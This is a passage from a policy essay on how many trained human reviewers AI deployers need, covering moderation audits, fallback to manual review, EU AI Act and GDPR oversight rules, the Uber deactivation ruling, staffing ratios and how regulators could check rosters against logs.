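digiQ, a Slovak group, submitted posts that were mostly hate speech in Slovak, and the Centre found against the platforms in 84% of those it reviewed. According to its report, nearly all of these posts had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed. This fits the employees' complaint about smaller languages, but it doesn't show how much Slovak hate speech the platforms caught.

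A random sample would give a better answer. If a platform gave the Centre, or a similar body, about 1,825 randomly chosen decisions, and roughly 5% were wrong, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within one percentage point. Taking a sample before and after a round of layoffs would show whether the error rate had changed. To detect missed violations, the sample would have to include posts on which the software took no action.

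### Why the remaining reviewers matter more

Checking an AI takes far fewer people than doing all its work. Suppose a platform reviews a random sample of 1,825 decisions every month in each of 80 languages, at 3 minutes a decision. That is 7,300 hours of work a month. A reviewer with 30 productive hours a week provides about 130 hours a month, so about 56 people would be enough. Appeals would need more staff. In the spring of 2020, people appealed 2.9% of YouTube's removals. At that rate, TikTok's 104 million removals in six months would lead to about 3 million appeals, which would occupy roughly 190 people at 3 minutes each. A company could therefore cut most of its moderators and still have enough staff for serious checks.

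But those 56 people are spread across many languages. Each language needs about 91 hours of checking a month, or 70% of one person's time. A company that hires only as many people as the workload requires will have one auditor for most languages, with nobody to cover an absence. If the Slovak auditor goes on leave for a month, the AI keeps deciding Slovak cases and nobody measures its mistakes. The company can't detect the gap from its backlog, because no posts are waiting for review.

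The auditor's mistakes also have wider effects than a moderator's, which are limited to the cases in one queue. If the auditor is too lenient, the company may conclude that the AI is too strict and adjust it, which changes decisions for everyone who posts in that language. With a second auditor, the company would see where the two disagree. Outsiders can offer only limited help, because the EU's public database of moderation decisions lacks language-specific data (*Trading nuance for scale?*, 2025).

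Meta's restructuring shows a similar trade-off in other kinds of work. Under Project OT, Meta planned to turn product teams of 10 to 20 people into "pods" of three to five. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter about software engineering, objects that a holiday, an illness and an urgent appointment can reduce such a team to two people, while a larger team would hardly notice. It adds that a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. A small team of specialists in the most serious kinds of content would have the same difficulty.

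Appeals also depend more heavily on the remaining staff once AI makes the first decision. Meta has promised to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts, but outsiders can rarely check how well this works. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. The Centre describes platforms in general as "unable or unwilling" to provide content, and platforms sometimes say they cannot find it. It is unknown whether a lack of staff is part of the reason.

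Outside appeals can't replace internal ones either. The Centre takes 65 days on average to decide. It has made more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' disputes, but knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's own arrangements for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with EU law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

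### Returning to manual review

A company may have to take its AI out of service, for example because of a serious fault, an attack or a court order. Attacks on user-facing AI tools already happen. In June 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI support assistant to get into prominent Instagram accounts, including a dormant one belonging to the Obama White House.

In 2020 the platforms could recover because their moderators were still employed and returned within months. A company that has deliberately cut its reviewers may have nobody to call back. In the earlier example, a queue of 600 flags an hour needed 33 reviewers on duty. If AI decided 90% of those flags, the company might keep only five reviewers on duty for the other 60. If the AI then stopped, those five could decide 100 cases an hour, and the backlog would grow by 500 an hour, or 12,000 a day.

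To return to 33 reviewers, the company needs 28 more people on duty at all times, which means hiring about 157 at 5.6 employees per seat. If hiring and training take six months, as in the earlier example of a minor language, nearly 2.2 million cases will be waiting by the time the recruits start. The restored team could clear only 60 more cases an hour than come in, so it would need more than four years to catch up. In practice, the company would leave most of those posts up or take them down without review.

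The remaining staff of about 28 people (5.6 for each of the five seats) would also have to train the 157 recruits while handling the most urgent cases. If the company had ended its vendor contracts, it would need new offices, equipment and supervisors too.

Meta's cancelled layoffs show that it is much easier to change course before staff leave. Mark Zuckerberg called off the planned November round before anyone had lost a job in it, whereas reversing the May cuts would have meant persuading people to come back. In July he conceded that AI agents had not improved as fast as the company had expected, but Reuters could not establish why he had changed his mind about the layoffs.

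Switching to a second AI system is faster than hiring a new workforce. If Meta kept Gemini ready after moving to Muse Spark, it might switch back within hours. This would protect against a fault in one model, but less well against a mistake both had learned. Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so two models trained on the same decisions could make the same mistakes. With fewer reviewers, there are fewer new human decisions to correct those mistakes. A drop in human review weakened Facebook's software in 2020.

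A company can limit these risks by continuing to send a small random share of cases to people. In the example, 5% of the 600 hourly flags is 30, which take an hour and a half to review, so two extra reviewers on duty could handle them. The reviewers should decide before they see the AI's answer. Their decisions would provide fresh training data and a measure of the AI's error rate, and the work would keep a few people practised in ordinary cases as well as hard ones. The company would still need many more people to take over the whole queue, but it would have experienced staff to train them.

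## What the law requires of staffing

A company that keeps enough experienced reviewers to take over from its AI usually does so by choice. European lawmakers have written detailed rules on human oversight, but even these leave most staffing decisions to the employer. A rule could settle how many reviewers there are, when they are present, what they must know, who covers for them, and what the company discloses about them. The main European rules deal mostly with what reviewers must know:

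| Rule | How many reviewers | When they are present | What they must know | Who covers for them | Staffing disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (providers) | Not set | Not set, but the system must allow oversight while in use | Enough to understand, override and stop the system | Not set | None |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) (remote biometric identification) | At least two per identification | Before anyone acts on it | Necessary competence and training | Not set | None |
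| AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Not set | Not set | Necessary competence and training | Not set | None |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not set | Before the decision, unless an exception applies | Enough to change the decision | Not set | None |
| Digital Services Act | Not set | Not set | Appropriate qualifications to supervise complaints | Not set | Moderators' numbers, qualifications and languages, for the largest platforms |

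The AI Act does not directly govern the two groups of reviewers about whom most is known. It does not list content moderation as a high-risk use, and it leaves motor vehicles largely to separate legislation.

Moderators come under the Digital Services Act instead. It requires online platforms, except those run by small firms, to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and bars them from leaving those decisions entirely to software. The law requires timely decisions but sets no deadline in days, and it does not limit how many complaints one person may supervise. A platform with only one qualified supervisor for a language could therefore argue that it complies as long as that person is working.

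### Duties split between provider and deployer

The AI Act comes closest to requiring staff cover in *Article 14* (European Commission), which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A provider can meet this design duty by building a system that somebody could oversee at 3 a.m., whether or not anyone is at work then. The system must also let its overseers notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

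The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A regulator might argue that a reviewer with 15 seconds per case and no colleague to consult lacks that support. Article 26 doesn't define "support", so it is unclear whether the argument would succeed.

The Act lets a provider indirectly set how many staff a deployer needs. Article 14 allows the provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. A company that sells software for screening job applications could therefore write in its instructions that one recruiter should review no more than 20 rejections an hour. An employer whose system rejected 100 applicants an hour would then need at least five recruiters to review them.

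Few providers are likely to set such a limit voluntarily, because it would make their product more expensive to use than a competitor's. The deployer could also object that Article 26 preserves its freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's measures. It is unclear how a court would reconcile that freedom with a fixed workload.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe a related problem in the Act's treatment of automation bias, where responsibility is divided unevenly between providers and deployers, and they find the duty to make overseers aware of the bias hard to enforce. The mismatch is plainer with staffing, because the provider has the more detailed duties under Article 14 but only the deployer can hire someone for the night shift.

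Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. If the instructions call for a reviewer and nobody is on duty, the deployer is no longer using the system as instructed. It has probably already broken the Act, but the explicit duty to suspend fits this case badly because it was written for systems that are used as instructed.

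The law treats banks as having met the duty to monitor their systems if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. The protection this provides depends on what a bank tells its supervisor, and U.S. Bank hid its alert caps from its own.

The same article is far more specific about police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect. They must generally request authorisation within 48 hours, and if the request is rejected, they must stop at once and delete the linked data. They must also report annually on their use of such systems. The EU set deadlines, automatic stops and regular reports where it worried about surveillance, but applied none of them to a shortage of reviewers.

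### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment's stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

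A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The fixed dates replaced a plan to start the duties once the Commission judged the supporting material ready. Deployers can therefore plan hiring around a known date. If a specialist reviewer takes six months to recruit and train, a company that wants one in place on 2 December 2027 has to begin by early June.

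The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to AI systems of every kind. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI literate, meaning they knew enough to use AI systems sensibly. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to help staff develop that literacy, and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Parliament and Council argue that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. A&O Shearman calls the new version an obligation of means, so a company must still make an effort.

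The difference matters for a team with high turnover. Suppose an employer trains all its reviewers every January and loses a third of them by June. It has plainly taken measures, but its current reviewers may not have attended the training. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether they knew enough. From December 2027, Article 26 will let regulators ask that again, but only about people who oversee systems on the high-risk list.

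The literacy duty usefully covers other people who operate AI systems on a company's behalf as well as its own staff, and the amendment kept that coverage. A firm that buys review work from a vendor therefore still has some responsibility for the training of the vendor's reviewers.

A less noticed part of the amendment moves AI in machines out of the AI Act's main regime and directs the Commission to add equivalent rules to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The provisions to be carried across include Article 14, on design for oversight, but not Article 26, on assigning competent people to do the overseeing. A factory robot will still need a means for people to oversee it, but the duty to assign competent people will have to come from other law, such as workplace safety law.

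### Two people for each face match

The AI Act's oversight rules set a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, for example when cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A shortage of verifiers therefore prevents action on a match instead of letting it go ahead unchecked.

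Suppose the operator of a railway station receives 60 possible matches an hour, and two people must each spend 3 minutes checking every match. The checks take 6 hours of work every hour, so the operator needs at least seven reviewers on duty to keep up. At 5.6 employees per seat, running the service around the clock takes about 39 people.

Absences also disrupt more shifts when the law requires two reviewers. In the earlier example, either reviewer could do the job alone and each was independently absent 10% of the time, so only 1% of shifts had no cover. If both are required, the operator can use the system on only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of shifts. Scheduling a third reviewer raises that to 97%. The operator has a good reason to pay for the third reviewer because it loses the use of the system when too few reviewers are present, whereas the harm from a system that fails open falls mostly on other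 people.

EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person to confirm a match in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Organisations in these areas are the most likely to want such systems. The police might then need only one person for a check that would require two in a shop.

Two reviewers can also be too busy to do the job well. The Act requires them to verify each match separately but sets no minimum time, so a team that falls behind can cut its time on each match from 3 minutes to 20 seconds and still comply.

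### What Uber's reviewers had done

A Dutch court has examined Uber's claim that two people reviewed each decision to close a driver's account for alleged fraud, though under a different law. Four drivers who lost their accounts relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that software makes alone.

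BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that Uber's software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of an operational risk team made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to consider other facts besides the software's findings. The team was based in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that both employees had to agree before Uber could close an account, and that the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

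On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its reviewers influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible in that case.

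Uber lost because it could not show what the two reviewers of each decision had contributed. The court did not find that Uber had too few staff, and the reviewers may have been careful. Having two reviewers per decision would have satisfied a rule based only on the number of reviewers.

The kind of evidence that satisfied the court takes time to produce. Suppose a company's software flags 100 accounts a day and two reviewers each spend 5 minutes on every file, for a total of about 17 hours. If one of them also interviews each account holder for half an hour, the total rises to about 67 hours, and the company needs about four times as many reviewers. The ruling did not make interviews compulsory, but a company that wants its reviews to survive a legal challenge needs enough staff to do more than read the software's reasons.

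*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on this ruling and two related ones, sets out the official guidance on Article 22. Human intervention must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision. This standard applies to the individual reviewer, so a company with one excellent reviewer and ten times as many cases as that person can handle could still meet it in the few cases the reviewer actually considers.

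Metikoš also criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. As a result, the three drivers won access to information about how Uber's software had judged them, but the fourth did not. Metikoš would extend the right to cases where a person made the final decision but an algorithm played a crucial part, as Austria's data protection authority did in 2020. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds human review avoids both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them, so it has a strong incentive to claim that the review is real.

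The AI Act avoids that incentive. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a human role does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. A deployer therefore cannot avoid the Act's duties by saying that a person checks everything.

A much larger penalty may have followed. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a compliance vendor's blog post, reports a fine of that size. VinciWorks, a training company, says the regulator was concerned that drivers lost their accounts without any meaningful human assessment. Neither source is first-hand, so the amount needs confirmation from the regulator.

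Kaamel points out that offering a human appeal afterwards doesn't necessarily change the fact that software made the original decision alone. A company that treated drivers' accounts as YouTube treated videos in 2020, acting first and hearing complaints later, would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as explicit consent. According to VinciWorks, those exceptions come with safeguards, which can include a right to have a person look at the decision. Everyone who uses that right joins a review queue that the company has to staff.

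### Standards and official guidance

Technical standards could add the detail that the AI Act lacks. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has clauses on reaction times, overload, and reviewing who is assigned to oversight. It also covers situations where a person could not intervene in real time. For biometric systems, it covers technical barriers against acting on unreviewed matches and ways to keep the two reviewers independent.

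The clause on overload is a promising place for a staffing requirement. Detailed rules on shifts and cover are unlikely, because that clause and the one on oversight assignments share one page of a draft of about 30 pages. Public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, and the final version may differ. The standard is intended primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A bank that buys a system may be able to learn from the standard how fast its reviewers need to react, but it will still have to work out how many to employ.

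The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, isn't binding. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate every action before it takes effect, "even if the volume of actions is high". It discourages letting the system act first and having people check afterwards, because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse.

The guide illustrates this with an insulin pump. The AI proposes each dose, and a doctor has to approve or adjust it before the patient can use it. AESIA offers the example only to explain the principle, but it can also be used to estimate how many staff the principle would require. Suppose 1,000 patients need a breakfast dose between 7 and 9 a.m. and each approval takes 2 minutes. The approvals would take about 33 hours of work, so 17 doctors would be needed for those two hours, doing nothing else. With 12 doctors,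 280 patients would still be waiting at 9 a.m.

AESIA does not specify the number of doctors, their shifts or a maximum wait. Its advice to check every action therefore creates a risk, because a patient may be harmed by not getting insulin as well as by getting the wrong dose. Hospitals that followed the advice without hiring more staff would have to either delay treatment or approve actions without thinking about them.

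The guide's advice on training and testing is more helpful. It recommends training that ends with an assessment, and a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately gives wrong answers so that the deployer can see whether reviewers notice. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The drawback is that a test run when reviewers aren't busy doesn't show what they catch at their normal pace of work.

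The guide also mentions a business continuity plan for restoring a process after someone switches the AI off, but it does not call for an equivalent plan for when the AI is running and the people are missing.

### The case for and against fixed ratios

Lawmakers could set a minimum staffing level, as the California bill would by requiring one remote assistant for every five driverless cars. An inspector can check compliance by counting cars and assistants. A legal minimum also protects the budget for reviewers, because a manager told to save money cannot go below it by arguing that oversight needs fewer people than before.

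For Waymo's February 2026 fleet of 3,000 cars, the bill's ratio would require 600 assistants on duty instead of about 70. In the earlier blackout example, 700 cars each asking for help every five minutes would have occupied 70 assistants. With 600 on duty, the company could handle requests from each of those cars every minute, which would take 350 assistants. The ratio would probably have prevented most of the waiting in San Francisco, provided the assistants could take over one another's work.

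If 70 assistants can keep up on an ordinary day, 600 would be idle at least 88% of the time. At 5.6 employees per seat, the company would need about 3,360 assistants instead of 390. Passengers would pay some of the added cost. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that keeps the cars off the road could also lead to more deaths.

Staffing ratios also go out of date. If lawmakers require one assistant for every five cars, and each car needs attention 10% of the time, the assistants are busy half the time, which leaves a sensible reserve. If better software then cuts the need for attention to 2%, they are busy only 10% of the time, and the company could fairly complain that the law makes it employ more assistants than it needs.

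A staffing ratio tied to the number of machines can also become far too lenient as AI improves, although critics usually warn that it will become too strict. Suppose the law requires one reviewer for every ten AI agents, and each agent sends 2 requests an hour that take 2 minutes each to answer. The reviewer is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If a new model lets each agent do five times as much work and send five times as many requests, the same reviewer receives 200 minutes of work an hour, and the company still complies with the law.

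The most serious objection is that a ratio measures only the number of people, regardless of what they do. A company could meet it with recruits in their first week, exhausted staff on a double shift, or 600 people in one building that loses power. Uber had two reviewers for each decision, which satisfied a count, but the arrangement still failed in court.

These objections are strong against detailed ratios but much weaker against a small fixed minimum. A law could require that whenever a high-risk system is running, at least one person is on duty who is qualified to judge its decisions and authorised to stop it. Better AI would not make this minimum obsolete, because it doesn't depend on the workload. Covering the post around the clock takes about six employees. A small firm that couldn't afford them could run the system only during office hours or share cover with other firms through a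 vendor. The minimum would not ensure enough staff for busy periods, so the law would need other rules as well.

### Rules that follow the workload

When the law limits response times, the number of reviewers a company needs adjusts automatically to the workload. The company needs fewer if the AI improves and sends fewer cases, and more if the work grows. California has taken this approach by requiring driverless-car companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

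Such a limit has to be worded carefully, because averages and yearly targets can hide long waits. If a company answers 97 of 100 calls in 5 seconds and leaves the other three callers on hold for ten minutes, its average is 23 seconds. Under a yearly target of 99%, a company with 10,000 calls a year could miss the limit on 100 of them and still comply, even if all 100 came on the evening of one blackout. Applying the limit separately to each hour, with no exemption for emergencies, would prevent this.

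The clock should also stop only when someone competent has dealt with the case. Otherwise, a company could meet the limit by letting software decide every case that is about to run late. A deadline gives reviewers another reason to hurry, so a regulator would also need to check how accurate their decisions are. One way is to mix test cases with known answers into the practice queue on a normal working day.

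Tested backup cover helps a company deal with rare events. A company with two review sites could be required to close one of them to new cases for an hour, four times a year. The regulator would then see how long cases waited and whether the other site had people who could read the languages needed. The regulator should choose the times, because a drill on a Tuesday morning would show little about how the company would cope on a Saturday night before Christmas. Drills in live services carry some risk, so the first site should be ready to resume work.

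Regulators would learn of staffing cuts sooner from direct notices than from the reports they receive now. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish their figures for July to December early the following year. If a company dismissed its Slovak moderators on 1 July, outsiders might not see the change until February. If companies had to notify the regulator before a planned layoff or the end of a vendor's contract, the regulator would have time to ask who will do the work. Companies cannot give advance notice of resignations, but they could report those that leave a gap within a few days.

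A company-wide threshold for reporting staff cuts could miss serious gaps. TikTok recently reported 3,738 moderators for the EU. If it had to report only cuts of more than 5%, it could lose 186 of them without telling anyone, enough to remove every moderator for several small languages. Separate thresholds for each language or specialism would catch such losses. Companies may reasonably object to publishing these gaps, since people who want to get banned material past a reviewer would read the notices. Notifying the regulator confidentially would avoid that problem.

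None of these measures helps on a night when reviewers are already missing. The law would also need a duty to slow or stop the system on such nights, similar to the workload limit that Reid and colleagues recommend. In the running example, a team of 33 handles 600 flags an hour at 91% utilisation. If only 29 people come to work, the company would have to reduce the flow to about 530 flags an hour to keep the same utilisation.

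The company could reduce the flow by flagging fewer cases, as U.S. Bank did. A duty to slow down therefore has to limit what the system does without changing the standard for flagging a case. A lender can process fewer applications that day, and a robotaxi company can take cars off the road, as Zoox does. A social media company can't ask people to post less, but it can stop recommending a flagged post until someone has reviewed it.

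Slowing down is not always safe. The insulin patients, for example, could not wait for more doctors to arrive. Each deployer would have to decide in advance, for each kind of case, whether the system should wait, use a cautious default or hand the work to someone else. The regulator would need access to that decision. For insulin, the default might be the last dose a doctor approved, if doctors agreed that this was safer than no dose.

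This duty would cost companies money, which is part of its purpose. At present, a deployer that leaves a shift unstaffed saves wages and usually keeps the system's full output. If leaving the shift unstaffed reduced output, managers would have a commercial reason to fill it.

### Whether regulators can check

Most of the evidence a regulator would need is already on companies' computers. Article 26 will require deployers to keep the logs a high-risk system generates for at least six months, if they control those logs. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the responsible person finally did. If the entries include the time and the reviewer's identity, an inspector can calculate the pace of review. A reviewer who approved 1,500 cases in an eight-hour shift averaged at most about 19 seconds per case. The inspector can also find gaps in human review, such as a night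 when the system acted on 400 cases between midnight and 6 a.m. and no person made a decision.

Logs record decisions, so an inspector cannot tell from them whether a reviewer who made none was on duty with nothing to do or at home. A name beside an approval also doesn't prove that the person read the case. The inspector therefore needs the roster, the training records and any contract with a vendor as well as the logs. If a deployer deletes its logs after six months, an inspector who arrives in October will find none from New Year's Eve.

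Comparing a roster with a log takes fairly little work and is a middle option between the checklists and the experiments that Langer and colleagues discuss. An inspector could choose ten shifts, including a public holiday and a night, and ask who was on duty, what each person was qualified to review and how long the oldest case had waited. This takes a few days and would reveal most of the gaps that a checklist misses, though only an experiment can establish whether the reviewers reviewed cases well.

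Regulators need staff too. Countries were slow to set up national authorities, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, so some of the bodies that will enforce human oversight were not ready in 2026. If they stay small, they will depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them.

U.S. Bank and Waymo both withheld such information, which is discouraging. Companies may also claim that staffing figures are a trade secret. When Uber made a similar claim about how its software reached decisions, the Amsterdam court ruled that it could not withhold everything, because it could have given partial information while protecting its secrets. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to staffing and see the figures without publishing them.

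The burden of proof may matter more than any particular number. The drivers did not have to find out how many people worked in Kraków or how long they spent on each file. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and it lost on this point for three drivers because it could not support the claim. A law could apply that approach generally by treating a decision as unreviewed unless the company can show who considered it, when, and with what authority to change it. Companies would then have to keep these records for every hour the system runs, including hours when no reviewer was present.
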